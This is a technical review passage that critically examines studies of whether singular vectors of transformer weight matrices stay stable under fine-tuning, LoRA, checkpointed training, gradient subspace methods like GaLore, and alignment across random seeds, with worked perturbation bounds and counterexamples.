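A swap in rank between singular vectors could produce both parts of the LLaMA3-8B result. Suppose the top two singular values are 10 and 9.5, and fine-tuning adds 0.2 to the first and 1 to the second. The values become 10.2 and 10.5, so the vectors swap ranks. The top two values have grown and both same-index cosines are zero, although neither vector has rotated.

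A new direction at the top fits less well. It would push the later vectors down by one place, so their same-index cosines would collapse too, but Si and colleagues found these to be high. Outright replacement remains possible, but it needs a very large update. If the new top left vector û₁ is orthogonal to the first k old ones, then ‖Wᵀû₁‖ is at most σₖ₊₁, and therefore

σ̂₁ = ‖Ŵᵀû₁‖ ≤ σₖ₊₁ + ‖E‖, or ‖E‖ ≥ σ̂₁ − σₖ₊₁

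For example, if the top singular value is 10 before and after fine-tuning and the eleventh was 4, a new top vector orthogonal to the old top ten requires an update of norm at least 6, which is 60 per cent of the original matrix's norm. The spectral analysis by Si and colleagues doesn't report the norm of the update or the gaps between singular values, so their cosines don't show whether vectors were replaced rather than exchanged or mixed.

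Their proposed training method doesn't help answer the question either. It is meant to rescale the top singular directions, but their implementation multiplies the entries in the first k rows and columns of W by trainable factors. Which entries these are depends on how the coordinates are numbered, and they have no special connection to the top singular vectors. The method's good benchmark scores are therefore not evidence that these vectors need to rotate.

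### Size, alignment and order

Changes in the order of the singular vectors don't affect the best-match measure. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the top ten left singular vectors of every matrix in several models, including LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics or code. After full fine-tuning, almost none of these vectors had a best match below the threshold, at thresholds from about 0.6 to 0.9. An equal mixture of two old vectors would score 0.71, which is below the 0.9 threshold, so most of the leading vectors had been neither replaced nor heavily mixed.

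This evidence makes an exchange of ranks the more likely explanation for the contrary finding, unless the run behind that finding made unusually large updates. It doesn't refute the finding, because the models (LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) and the training data differed.

Yu and colleagues measured the relative size of the update by dividing the largest singular value of E by that of W. The smaller this ratio, the higher the cosine between the old and new top singular vectors. In a few cases the ratio was about 1 and the vector still hardly moved, because the top singular vectors of E lined up with those of W. This agrees with the first-order formula, since an update of the form c·u₁v₁ᵀ changes only the first singular value.

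They repeated the calculation at ranks 5, 10 and 100, dividing the i-th singular value of E by the i-th singular value of W. This ratio is harder to interpret because all of E acts on W's hundredth singular vector, not only E's hundredth component. The amount of rotation also depends on the gaps between σ₁₀₀ and nearby singular values, not on σ₁₀₀ itself. Without the gaps, one can't tell whether the lower-ranked vectors mixed only with vectors that have similar singular values or rotated further.

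Yu and colleagues argue that singular vectors remain stable during fine-tuning because pretraining has already produced directions that later tasks can use. To test this, they fine-tuned small image models, pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures, on either correct or shuffled labels. The singular vectors changed much more with shuffled labels. But memorising arbitrary labels may require larger updates, and by their analysis rotation depends mainly on update size. Comparing the two cases at equal ‖E‖ would separate the two explanations.

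The finding that models pretrained on more images keep their singular vectors better during later training has a similar problem. Each model trained for 200 passes over its data, which in batches of 64 is about 156,000 steps for 50,000 images but only about 3,200 for 1,000 images. The models with more data therefore also trained for far more steps, which by itself could have produced larger singular values and wider gaps between them.

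Across the 32 models, the stability of singular vectors had no consistent relation to accuracy on the new task. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in training recipes. Some recipes nearly freeze the pretrained weights, so the singular vectors may be stable only because the weights could hardly change.

### What swapping singular vectors tests

Yu and colleagues also took BERT models fine-tuned on four language tasks and replaced the fine-tuned singular vectors with the pretrained ones, keeping the fine-tuned singular values. Performance hardly changed. Exchanging the top 30 vectors between models fine-tuned on different tasks reduced performance only slightly and occasionally improved it, whereas substituting random vectors or zeros reduced it severely.

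This is good evidence that the tasks do not need different leading parts of the matrix, but weaker evidence about individual vectors. Singular values changed little in most of the models, so restoring the old top 30 vectors nearly restores the old top-30 part of the matrix, UₖΣₖVₖᵀ. The swap would succeed even if fine-tuning had thoroughly mixed the vectors within each group of close singular values, provided it mixed the left and right vectors in the same way, because such mixing hardly changes the product. The random control is too easy to beat because it removes the whole leading subspace.

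Their training method has the same ambiguity. It freezes the singular vectors of the four MLP matrices in the last two layers of DeBERTa-v3, a language model with 184 million parameters. For each of the four, it trains a 300 × 300 matrix M and adds it to the top of Σ. This gives 360,000 trainable parameters, or 0.2 per cent of the model. The method averaged 86.7 on GLUE, a set of language tasks, compared with 88.3 for full fine-tuning.

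But M is a full matrix, not a diagonal one. If Σₖ + M has the singular value decomposition AΣ′Bᵀ, the singular vectors of the resulting weights are UₖA and VₖB, so the supposedly frozen vectors can rotate freely within their 300-dimensional subspaces. The method fixes only the two subspaces, and these don't have to be the leading ones. In a test with blocks of 200 directions, performance differed only modestly between blocks from the top, middle and end of the spectrum.

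### Leading subspaces under fine-tuning

*CERSA* (Ge, Geng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that fine-tuning preserves the leading singular subspaces but not necessarily the individual singular vectors. For each weight matrix, the method keeps the smallest number k of singular directions that account for a chosen share of the sum of squared singular values, usually 90 to 95 per cent, and trains a full k × k matrix between the frozen bases.

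To test the hypothesis, they fully fine-tuned ViT-Large, an image model with a width of 1,024, on eight classification datasets. The overlap between the subspaces before and after fine-tuning, averaged over the matrices of each type, was between 99.55 and 99.96 per cent for queries, keys and values. The blocks often cover 10 to 50 per cent of all dimensions, so unrelated subspaces would overlap by 10 to 50 per cent, still far less than the measured overlap.

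An average this high can still occur when a direction has been lost. In one comparison, Ge and colleagues use 287 directions per matrix as a uniform substitute for the 90 per cent cut-off. With that many directions, an overlap of 99.55 per cent leaves a total squared length of 287 × 0.0045 ≈ 1.3 outside the old subspace, so one old direction could have disappeared completely. The loss may also be spread over several directions near the cut-off, if the singular values there are close together.

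The overlap also can't show whether the singular vectors rotated within the subspace. In an ablation that hints at an answer, training the full core matrix gave an average accuracy of 90.7 per cent on three datasets, compared with 90.0 per cent when only its diagonal was trainable. The full matrix can rotate the vectors within the block, which the diagonal can't, but it also has k times as many parameters. Either advantage could explain a difference this small.

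### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

Two papers led by Hangzhan Jin report that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produce coinciding curves of singular vector rotation, even though the two methods train models differently. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass some check.

The earlier paper, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), is an unfinished draft. It covers LLaMA-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both trained on a game in which the player makes 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test of generalisation. LLaMA's score on this test peaked at 17.5 per cent early in supervised training, fell to 9.0 per cent, and recovered to 15.4 per cent after reinforcement learning. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals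 OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) extends the study to more tasks and checkpoints.

Both papers plot principal angles between the singular subspaces of the base model and those of each fine-tuned version. The angles start at about 25 to 30 degrees and rise to 90. Both papers include every singular vector, and on the shorter side of a full-rank matrix these vectors span the whole space, so every angle is zero regardless of fine-tuning. Only the longer side can give nonzero angles. LLaMA's key matrix is 1,024 × 4,096, so its curve must be for a 1,024-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional input space. The MLP matrix is 14,336 × 4,096, so its curve must be for a 4,096-dimensional subspace of the 14,336-dimensional output space.

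Unrelated subspaces of those sizes would give almost the same curves. For two large random subspaces that each fill a fraction a of the space, with a at most one half, the largest squared cosine of the angles between them is close to 4a(1 − a). This makes the smallest angle about 30 degrees for the key matrix and 25 degrees for the MLP matrix. The largest angle is close to 90 degrees for both.

It is hard to believe that fine-tuning turned the subspaces this far. Since v₁ = (Ŵᵀu₁ − Eᵀu₁)/σ₁ and Ŵᵀu₁ lies in the new input subspace, the sine of the smallest angle is at most ‖E‖/σ₁. The same bound holds on the output side. A smallest angle of 25 degrees therefore requires an update whose norm is at least 42 per cent of the matrix's norm. But supervised training used a learning rate of one millionth, and the singular values plotted in the papers changed by at most 0.005. It seems more likely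 that the wrong matrices were compared. If so, the match between the supervised and reinforcement curves is not evidence that the two methods rotate vectors equally, because any two unrelated pairs of matrices of the same shape would match just as well.

The later paper also has a table for leading right subspaces, which is more plausible:

| Vectors included | Supervised stage | Reinforcement stage |
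|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00° | 0.27° |
| 16 | 0.09° | 0.77° |
| 64 | 0.71° | 0.94° |
| 384 | 0.88° | 1.00° |
| 512 | 13.93° | 1.03° |

According to the caption, all angles are measured from the base model, although the heading "SFT-to-RL" suggests the second set is measured from the supervised model. Either way, the leading subspaces hardly moved, and even the top vector rotated by well under a degree. This agrees with Yu and colleagues but not with the near-orthogonality reported for LLaMA3-8B. These angles also can't come from the same matrix as the earlier curves, because enlarging two subspaces never increases the smallest angle between them.

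The jump at 512 could occur without any special effect of supervised training. Qwen's key and value matrices have 512 rows. If the table describes one of them, its last line includes the right singular vector for the smallest of the 512 singular values, which can mix with all the input directions whose singular value is zero. In a larger matrix, a similar jump could occur if the 512th and 513th singular values are close.

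Jin and colleagues conclude that rotation matters more than singular values, though they don't explain the rotation pattern. In their main experiment, they restored either the singular values or the singular vectors of an earlier checkpoint. Restoring the values changed performance very little, while restoring the vectors changed it considerably. This outcome was nearly guaranteed. Restoring all the vectors gives the matrix U_old Σ_new V_oldᵀ, which differs from the old matrix by the largest change in any singular value, about 0.005. Restoring them therefore undoes practically the whole update, so the experiment shows that the update matters but doesn't show that it works through rotation.

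The small change in the singular values is also unsurprising. To first order, the i-th singular value changes by uᵢᵀEvᵢ, a diagonal entry of UᵀEV. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an update with no preferred direction puts on average only 1/4,096 of its squared Frobenius norm on that diagonal. Nearly any small update will therefore look like rotation if the test is whether the singular values barely change.

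The earlier paper gives a theoretical reason for rotation. Inserting a rotation and its inverse between two consecutive linear maps, such as W_V and W_O, rotates the singular vectors of both but leaves the function unchanged. But the loss doesn't change along such a path either, so its gradient has no component in that direction and plain gradient descent doesn't step that way.

In a more useful experiment, Jin and colleagues removed from each gradient everything that acts on the top singular subspaces. This raised accuracy on the changed card rules by an average of 1.6 percentage points across twelve checkpoints, or about four of the 234 test problems. Because this protects whole blocks, any benefit would be evidence about subspaces and the map between them, not about individual vectors.

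### Intruder dimensions

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It freezes W and trains only an added matrix (α/r)BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and α sets the scale. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that this often produces top-ten singular vectors unlike any old one. They call these intruder dimensions and define them as new singular vectors whose largest cosine with any single old vector is below a threshold. (The formula omits the absolute value, without which a mere change of sign could count as an intruder, but a figure caption includes it.)

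Intruders appeared in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, and in RoBERTa, a smaller language model, at ranks up to 16. They were absent from the LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics with rank 2,048. A larger learning rate produced more of them.

A likely reason is that LoRA concentrates its update in a few directions. An update of rank 8 and Frobenius norm 1 has a spectral norm of at least 1/√8 ≈ 0.35, while a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with the same Frobenius norm has a spectral norm of only about 0.03. LoRA can therefore move a direction into the top ten singular vectors with a smaller Frobenius norm than a spread-out update would need.

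Shuttleworth and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which adding λvvᵀ to W, where v is a random vector and λ exceeds W's top singular value, creates an intruder close to v. The comparison with LoRA is imperfect because only A starts out random, and A determines the input side of the update. They count intruders among the left singular vectors, which are on the output side, where B starts at zero and takes its directions from gradients.

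However, a low best match doesn't prove that a direction is new. The left singular vectors of a square matrix form a basis, so every vector lies in their span. According to an appendix to the paper, a vector in n dimensions can have a best match as low as 1/√n. A better test is whether an intruder lies outside the span of the leading old vectors.

Sixteen old vectors can mix so evenly that every new one has a cosine of ±0.25 with each of them. With a threshold of 0.5, all the top ten would count as intruders, although the 16-dimensional subspace hadn't changed at all. If the sixteen singular values lay between 9.9 and 10, an update of norm 0.1 would be enough to do this. A direct test for an intruder y is its squared length within the span of the first m old vectors:

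p = (u₁ᵀy)² + … + (uₘᵀy)²

With m = 16, the projection p is 1 for the even mixture and would be about 0.004 for an unrelated direction in 4,096 dimensions. The controls in the main text vary the threshold, the number of vectors examined, the LoRA variant, the random seed and the learning rate, but none measures this projection, so they do not rule out mixing.

Full fine-tuning started from the same matrices, with the same gaps, and produced almost no intruders. This is indirect evidence that small gaps alone are not the cause, although the two kinds of update may have differed in norm.

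In plots of the cosines between old and new vectors, the old vectors also reappear one or more places further down, as if other vectors had been inserted above them. If an intruder were a mixture of two old vectors, only one direction in their plane would be orthogonal to it, so the two could not both reappear intact. This argument is weaker for larger mixtures. If the intruder were an even mixture of 16 old vectors, each of the 16 could still have a match with a cosine of 0.94. But the matches would need components along the same direction outside the old span, so the leading subspace would have gained a new direction even though the intruder itself lay within the old span.

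The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the strength of the highest-ranked intruder in each matrix by a factor λ. They measured accuracy on the new task and forgetting, the rise in the model's loss on text like its pretraining data. In RoBERTa trained with rank 8 to detect duplicate questions, setting λ to 0.7 reduced forgetting by 33 per cent without lowering accuracy. Weakening old singular vectors of similar strength increased forgetting.

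In all six tabulated RoBERTa settings, reducing the top intruders to a tenth of their strength left 10 to 52 per cent less forgetting than in the unmodified LoRA model, while accuracy on the new task fell by 3 to 19 per cent. These directions therefore seem to carry something learned during fine-tuning and little that the pretrained model needed. They are unlikely to be only mixtures of useful old directions that LoRA amplified, because weakening such a mixture slightly might help, but nearly removing it should do harm.

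## Whether singular directions move between training checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. Comparing the singular vectors of successive checkpoints should show when a direction appears, settles or vanishes, though a direction that seems to vanish may only have mixed with others that have similar singular values.

### A direction that vanishes while its block stays the same

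Suppose an OV matrix has singular values 5.015, 5.005, 4.995 and 4.985 at checkpoint A, and all its other singular values are 3 or less. An analyst has found that the second output direction, u₂, promotes the names of months. By checkpoint B, training has multiplied both the four left vectors and the four right vectors by

R = ½ [[1, 1, 1, 1], [1, −1, 1, −1], [1, 1, −1, −1], [1, −1, −1, 1]]

and left the singular values unchanged. The update that does this has a norm of 0.021, or 0.4 per cent of the matrix's norm.

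Each new vector has an absolute cosine of 0.5 with each of the four old ones. The best match for u₂ is 60 degrees away, so a search for any vector with a cosine above 0.6 finds nothing. The analyst might conclude that the head had stopped writing months.

The block of four singular vectors spans the same subspace at both checkpoints, with an overlap of 1, and u₂ equals ½(û₁ − û₂ + û₃ − û₄). Given the input v₂, checkpoint A produces 5.005u₂ and checkpoint B produces 5.000u₂ + 0.005u₁ + 0.010u₄, which differ in direction by 0.13°. If a third checkpoint undid the update, the months direction would reappear as a singular vector, although the head had been writing months throughout.

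By Wedin's theorem, the block can lose a direction completely only if the update's norm is at least half the gap of 1.985, about 47 times the norm of this update. Losing a direction would reduce the block's overlap to 0.75 or less.

The four singular values differ slightly, so each checkpoint has its own well-defined singular vectors, and these did change. But if the block and the map inside it stay the same, the change is not evidence of new behaviour. Saving checkpoints more often would help an analyst follow vectors through an avoided crossing, but it wouldn't make the individual vectors more meaningful.

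### A control that removes time

The example assumes both matrices are known exactly. When they are estimates, their subspaces can differ even if the true subspace has not changed. Thomas (2026) measured the size of this effect for gradients, not weights, in *No Subspace to Track*. The gradient of a weight matrix has the same shape as the matrix, and each entry gives the change in the loss per unit change in the corresponding weight. Each training step estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a small sample of the data.

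Thomas's subject is GaLore, a training method that saves memory by working only in the span of the gradient's top r left singular vectors. GaLore recomputes this subspace at intervals, typically every 50 to 200 steps. The usual assumption is that the subspace drifts slowly enough to track. Thomas measures its movement with the distance

√(2r − 2(cos θ₁ + … + cos θᵣ))

which is zero when two subspaces coincide and reaches its maximum, √(2r), when they are orthogonal. In Pythia-160M with r = 128, subspaces one refresh interval apart differed by 0.742 of the maximum. This looks like fast rotation.

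As a control, Thomas froze a pretrained checkpoint, computed gradients on disjoint minibatches of eight 512-token sequences, and compared the top 128 directions from one minibatch with those from another. The distance between the two subspaces, averaged over four weight matrices, was 0.725 of the maximum. Only the sample differed, so this distance is the noise floor for comparisons between training steps.

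| Subspaces compared | Distance as a share of the maximum | Approximate mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same step, different minibatches | 0.725 | 0.47 |
| One refresh interval apart | 0.742 | 0.45 |
| Two random subspaces | 0.80 | 0.35 |

(The last row is a calculation for 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the size that applies here.)

Most of the apparent rotation is therefore sampling noise, but the amount of real motion is less certain. Thomas repeated the control at five points in pretraining and found floors between 0.65 and 0.71, with the lowest at the earliest point. The 0.742 figure comes from a separate measurement during training. If that measurement was made early in training, the mean cosine fell from about 0.58 to 0.45 over the interval, and a fair part of the rotation was real motion.

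Thomas also reports distances of 97 to 99.6 per cent of the maximum during the training of Pythia-1B. These can hardly be distances between subspaces, because the reported value for r = 64 is 99.6 per cent, while two random 64-dimensional subspaces would be about 92 per cent of the maximum apart in that model's residual stream and 96 per cent apart in its wider MLP space. Comparing vectors index by index would produce numbers like these.

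The same mistake would explain another odd result. Thomas averaged the data behind the subspace over about 10,000 steps, and 98 per cent of the average carried over from one refresh to the next. The subspace still appeared to move by 84 per cent of the maximum at each refresh. An index-by-index comparison can easily show such movement when directions mix within a subspace.

### How many directions are reproducible

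According to Thomas, about 39 of the 128 directions are reproducible. This number is 128 times the subspace overlap, not a count of directions that matched individually. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would give 128²/768 ≈ 21. If about 25 directions were shared exactly and the rest were random, the result would be the observed 39.

The chance level also matters for the claim that the reproducible core shrinks in larger models:

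| Model | Width | Reported reproducible directions | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 50 | 32 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 38 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 33 | 16 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 25 | 8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 25 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 21 | 4 |

These runs used smaller minibatches, which is why the figure for Pythia-160M is 38 here rather than 39. The excess over chance is between 17 and 19 at every size. Treating some directions as exactly shared and the rest as random gives a shared core that falls from about 30 to 18. On either calculation, the falling chance level accounts for more than half of the reported decline.

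The gradient's spectrum explains why so few directions stay the same when the minibatch changes. The strongest directions, at most about 20, account for half of the sum of the squared singular values, and the spectrum then declines smoothly. The 128th and 129th singular values differ by only about 0.5 per cent, so Wedin's theorem gives no guarantee for a cut between them once the norm of the noise exceeds about 0.25 per cent of either value. Moving the cut a little would not help, because neighbouring values in this smooth part differ by at most about 3 per cent.

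### Why averaging helps so little

If the weak singular values were pure noise, averaging gradients over 64 minibatches would shrink them eightfold. Thomas found that they shrank only about 2.5- to 4-fold, which suggests that much of this part of the spectrum is real signal without a spectral gap. The averaging reduced the disagreement between subspaces by 24 per cent in Pythia-160M and by 29 per cent in Pythia-2.8B. If the rate for Pythia-160M continued, halving the disagreement would take tens of thousands of minibatches.

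The gradient over a whole finite dataset is a fixed matrix, so its top 128 singular directions span a definite subspace unless the 128th and 129th singular values are exactly equal. Thomas's conclusion that no amount of averaging would make the subspace well defined is therefore too strong. Averaging only has to bring the noise well below the existing gap between those two values, though this may take far too much compute in practice.

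GaLore still works because it doesn't need the same subspace each time. In Pythia-1B, the recomputed subspaces each captured 67 to 73 per cent of the gradient's squared norm. Reducing the subspace rank r from 128 to 64 raised perplexity from 27.9 to 29.8 in a single run, so directions that are not individually reproducible can still be useful together.

### What carries over to weights

The weight matrix at a given checkpoint is known exactly rather than estimated, so repeating the decomposition gives the same vectors, apart from signs and rounding. The noise floor of 0.725 and the count of 39 therefore don't apply to weights. The spacing of 0.5 per cent doesn't apply either, because weight matrices have their own spectra. But cutting a block between two close singular values is still risky.

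Sampling also affects weights indirectly, because each training step uses a random minibatch and a different data order would have led to slightly different weights. The equivalent of Thomas's control would be to train two copies of one checkpoint on different minibatches for the same number of steps. If a singular vector turned because of something common to all the data, it should turn the same way in both copies. If it turned because of the particular minibatches, the angle between the two copies' vectors would be about √2 times the angle between each vector and the original, at least for small turns. In both cases the weights have moved, whereas two gradient estimates from the same step can differ without any movement.

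### Settling during pretraining

Yu and colleagues pretrained a small image model, with six layers and a width of 192, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. They compared the leading singular vectors of the last layer's MLP weight matrices at successive checkpoints. The vectors shifted considerably early in training, then changed less and less, and were almost perfectly aligned from one checkpoint to the next by the later stages.

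The singular vectors may settle because training finds good directions and keeps them, or simply because the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, falls. It followed a cosine schedule over 200 passes through the data. If the schedule ended at zero, as such schedules usually do, the learning rate was on average about 120 times higher in the first 20 passes than in the last 20. The vectors would then settle even if training favored no particular directions. Dividing each turn by the norm of the update between the checkpoints would help to separate the two explanations, and reporting the gaps between singular values would show whether the vectors had become better separated.

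Weights may keep turning throughout training if the learning rate doesn't fall. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that weight decay eventually balances the growth caused by updates, after which the angle between successive weight matrices stays roughly constant. This angle treats the whole matrix as one long vector, so it doesn't measure how far the singular vectors turn. For example, changing diag(10, 5) to diag(10, 6) turns the matrix by 4.4° but doesn't turn its singular vectors. The earlier perturbation of diag(10, 9.9) turned the singular vectors by 31.7° but the matrix by only 0.6°.

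The gaps between singular values can also change greatly during training. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu trained small transformers on two artificial language tasks, balanced brackets and SCAN, which tests whether a model can combine known commands in new ways. The models showed grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy after a long period of poor generalisation. When test accuracy first passed 95 per cent, the top two singular values of a query matrix differed by only 2 to 19 per cent. By the end of training, the first was thousands of times the second on the bracket task and about 6 to 12 times on SCAN.

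A label for the top singular vector would therefore have been least reliable around when the model learned to generalise. Xu reports the singular values but not the angles, so it's unclear how far the vectors turned. Runs without weight decay didn't grok, and their top two singular values were still within 20 per cent of each other at the end.

### A stability coefficient computed from a bound

Xu also applies the Davis–Kahan theorem to training itself, using recent updates in place of weights. Each update, with all its parameters flattened into one long vector, becomes a row of a matrix X with ten rows. The 10 × 10 matrix G = XXᵀ contains the dot products between these updates. As training proceeds, the newest update replaces the oldest and G changes by ΔG. For the j-th eigenvalue of G, with gap gⱼ to its nearest neighbour, Xu defines the stability coefficient

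αⱼ = 1 − ‖ΔG‖²_F/gⱼ²

and sets negative values to zero. (The definition allows a constant in front of the fraction, but Xu considers 1 sufficient.) In GPT-2, the mean coefficient was 0.82 for the dominant direction, 0.23 for the two directions on either side of the largest gap, and about zero for the rest.

If sin θ is at most ‖ΔG‖_F/gⱼ, then αⱼ is the smallest value cos²θ could take. A coefficient of 0.82 would then allow a turn of up to 25° each time the window moves, and 0.23 would allow up to 61°, but the coefficients don't measure how far directions actually turned. A coefficient of zero means only that the bound gives no guarantee, although Xu takes it to mean that the direction is unstable.

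High values are not fully reliable either, because the formula uses the gaps of only one of the two matrices. The bound that Yu, Wang and Samworth proved for this case has an extra factor of 2, which would reduce 0.82 to roughly 0.27. The factor matters in their example with diag(5, 3, 1), where the middle eigenvector turns by 90° but Xu's formula gives it a coefficient of about 0.5.

A more basic problem is that each eigenvector of G is a list of ten numbers, one for each update in the window, and not a direction in parameter space. Suppose the dot product between two updates always depends only on how many steps apart they are, and shrinks as they get further apart. Then G never changes, so every coefficient is 1 if the eigenvalues are distinct. But after ten steps the window contains ten new updates, and the dominant direction in parameter space may have rotated a long way.

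### Measured drift in the parameters

*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) repeats the coefficients and also measures the main direction in which the weights of a 51-million-parameter model moved during training. This direction is the top singular vector of a matrix whose rows are the model's total displacements from a starting point, so it isn't a singular vector of any weight matrix. Its cosine between adjacent time windows averaged 0.80, but between the early and later parts of training it was only 0.32, an angle of about 71°. Small turns between neighbouring checkpoints can therefore add up to a large one, though Xu also changed the training objective between the two parts.

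Xu explains the agreement between adjacent windows with the coefficient of 0.82, but that value is for GPT-2, a different model. The windows also overlap, which makes their directions similar regardless of the model's behavior.

The main direction accounts for about 79 per cent of the squared displacement, but this is not strong evidence of a preferred path by itself, because a random walk with equal-sized steps in a space with millions of dimensions would give 8/π², or 81 per cent. When Xu rescales all displacements to the same length, the share is 71 to 72 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the random walk. The real steps were not of equal size, so the close match may be partly coincidence. The cosine of 0.32 is better evidence of a persistent direction, because a random walk's displacements over separate intervals would be almost exactly orthogonal.

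## Comparing directions between models trained from different seeds

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the data, usually produce models that perform about equally well. If a singular vector of one model corresponds to a feature, it is natural to look for the same vector in the other. The perturbation theorems don't help, because they need a small difference between the two matrices. Let W_A and W_B be the matching weight matrices, and let σ₁, u₁ and v₁ be the top singular value of W_A and its vectors. If W_B has no special relation to these vectors, u₁ᵀW_Bv₁ is close to zero, so E = W_B − W_A satisfies

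|u₁ᵀEv₁| ≈ σ₁

and ‖E‖ is at least about σ₁. A guarantee based on the gaps of W_A requires ‖E‖ to be less than half the gap, but no gap can be larger than σ₁. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing, for single vectors or for blocks.

### Each run has its own coordinates

The rotation of the residual stream that Elhage and colleagues described leaves a transformer's function exactly unchanged if the model uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, as *ARO* (2026) notes. A rotation doesn't change that number, so it makes no difference whether it comes before or after the normalisation. (Any learned scaling factors first have to be folded into the neighbouring weights.)

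Suppose model B is model A with its 768-dimensional residual stream rotated by a random R. The two models compute the same function, but where A's OV matrices have singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ, B's have Ruᵢ and Rvᵢ. Cosines between singular vectors with the same index are roughly 0.04, and even the best match among a head's 64 vectors is typically only about 0.09. A low cosine between the raw singular vectors of two seeds is therefore no evidence that the models have different features.

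Neurons and heads can also be ordered differently in models trained from different seeds, so head 7 of layer 9 in one model need not correspond to head 7 of layer 9 in another. To align two transformers, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) estimates one rotation for the whole residual stream, a reordering of the neurons in each MLP, and a matching of the heads in each layer.

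*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) shows how to match neurons in a simpler network. The method joins each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into one list, then finds the one-to-one assignment that minimizes the total squared distance between matched lists. This works because the network's inputs and output classes are the same in every run. In a transformer, the lists are written in the coordinates of the residual stream, so matching neurons sensibly requires the right rotation between the two models' streams.

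### Fitting a rotation, and how it can mislead

The usual way to find the rotation is to run both models on the same text. Let the columns of X_A and X_B be the two models' stream vectors at one layer for the same n tokens. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix R that makes

‖RX_B − X_A‖_F

as small as possible. If X_A X_Bᵀ has the singular value decomposition PSQᵀ, the answer is R = PQᵀ. One can then compare W_A with RW_BRᵀ instead of with W_B.

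This assumes that the two models represent the same things at that layer and differ only by a rotation, and that the text covers the directions of interest. In the formula Choy uses, the first-order change in PQᵀ is divided by the sum of two singular values, so R is poorly determined among directions where both are small. If stream vectors rarely point in some directions, the data barely constrain how to align those directions, and singular vectors of the weights may well lie there.

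A rotation has many free parameters, about 131,000 in 512 dimensions, so it can also produce agreement where none exists. In the extreme case, an analyst fits R to the singular vectors themselves. Some rotation carries any set of orthonormal vectors onto any other set of the same size, so every cosine comes out as 1. Fitting on activations is safer but not immune. If X_A and X_B contain nothing but independent random numbers, the cosine between X_A and RX_B, each treated as one long vector, still comes to about

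0.85√(d/n)

when n is much larger than d. With 512 dimensions and 5,120 tokens that is about 0.27, and with only 51 tokens the fit is almost perfect, at about 0.97. On new tokens, the same rotation would give a cosine near zero. Agreement therefore counts only on data that played no part in the fit.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) applied this method to nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional stream. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of directions, on one seed's activations. The SAE reconstructed another seed's activations less accurately than predicting the average activation would. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch, the share of variance it explained was within 0.025 of its share on the original seed.

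So most of the variance in the two models' activations has the same structure up to a rotation. The result is weaker evidence about directions with little variance, since a dictionary can explain 90 per cent of the variance while missing many of them. It also concerns activations, not weights. McCann treated aligned weights as the same only if the mean squared error between them was below 0.001, and in a smaller test model all comparisons between seeds failed this requirement.

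McCann also concludes that R is a uniformly random rotation, because its distance from the identity and the distribution of its eigenvalues match the predictions for one. But a matrix that only permutes the coordinates in a single cycle would also pass both tests. The tests therefore show that the seeds don't share coordinates, but they don't show that every rotation is equally likely.

McCann also found that dictionaries trained on different seeds had output directions that matched with a mean cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, even without alignment. This is hard to explain by a random rotation, after which the best match among 16,000 directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the dictionaries started from the same initial directions and many of these hardly moved.

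### Vocabulary coordinates

Models with the same tokenizer do share one set of coordinates, the list of tokens. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, with one column per token, and W_U the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. The product

M = W_U W_OV W_E

has one row and one column for every token. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount by which attending to token j directly raises the score of token i. If the stream rotates, the product becomes

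(W_U Rᵀ)(R W_OV Rᵀ)(R W_E) = W_U W_OV W_E

so M stays the same and needs no fitted alignment. For attention scores the corresponding product is W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, and a single output direction u becomes the list of token scores W_U u, as in Millidge and Black's method.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to all the main weight matrices of a transformer. It ignores biases and layer normalisation, and uses the transpose of the embedding matrix where the algebra calls for an inverse. The derivation also needs a linear output layer, which GPT-2 has but BERT doesn't. It further assumes that W_E describes the input to each head, but in later layers W_E describes only part of that input, because heads there also receive what earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

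The singular vectors of M are generally not those of W_OV mapped into token space, because W_E and W_U stretch some directions more than others. Two equal singular values of W_OV can become well separated in M if W_U stretches one output direction twice as much as the other. The gaps between singular values therefore have to be measured again in M.

Unequal stretching can also make unrelated directions look similar. Suppose W_U stretches one of 768 stream directions 20 times as much as the rest. A typical random vector has 1/768 of its squared length along that direction before the stretching and about a third afterwards. Two unrelated random vectors then typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.34 in vocabulary coordinates, compared with about 0.04 in the stream. A fair baseline is therefore the similarity between unrelated directions after the same projection.

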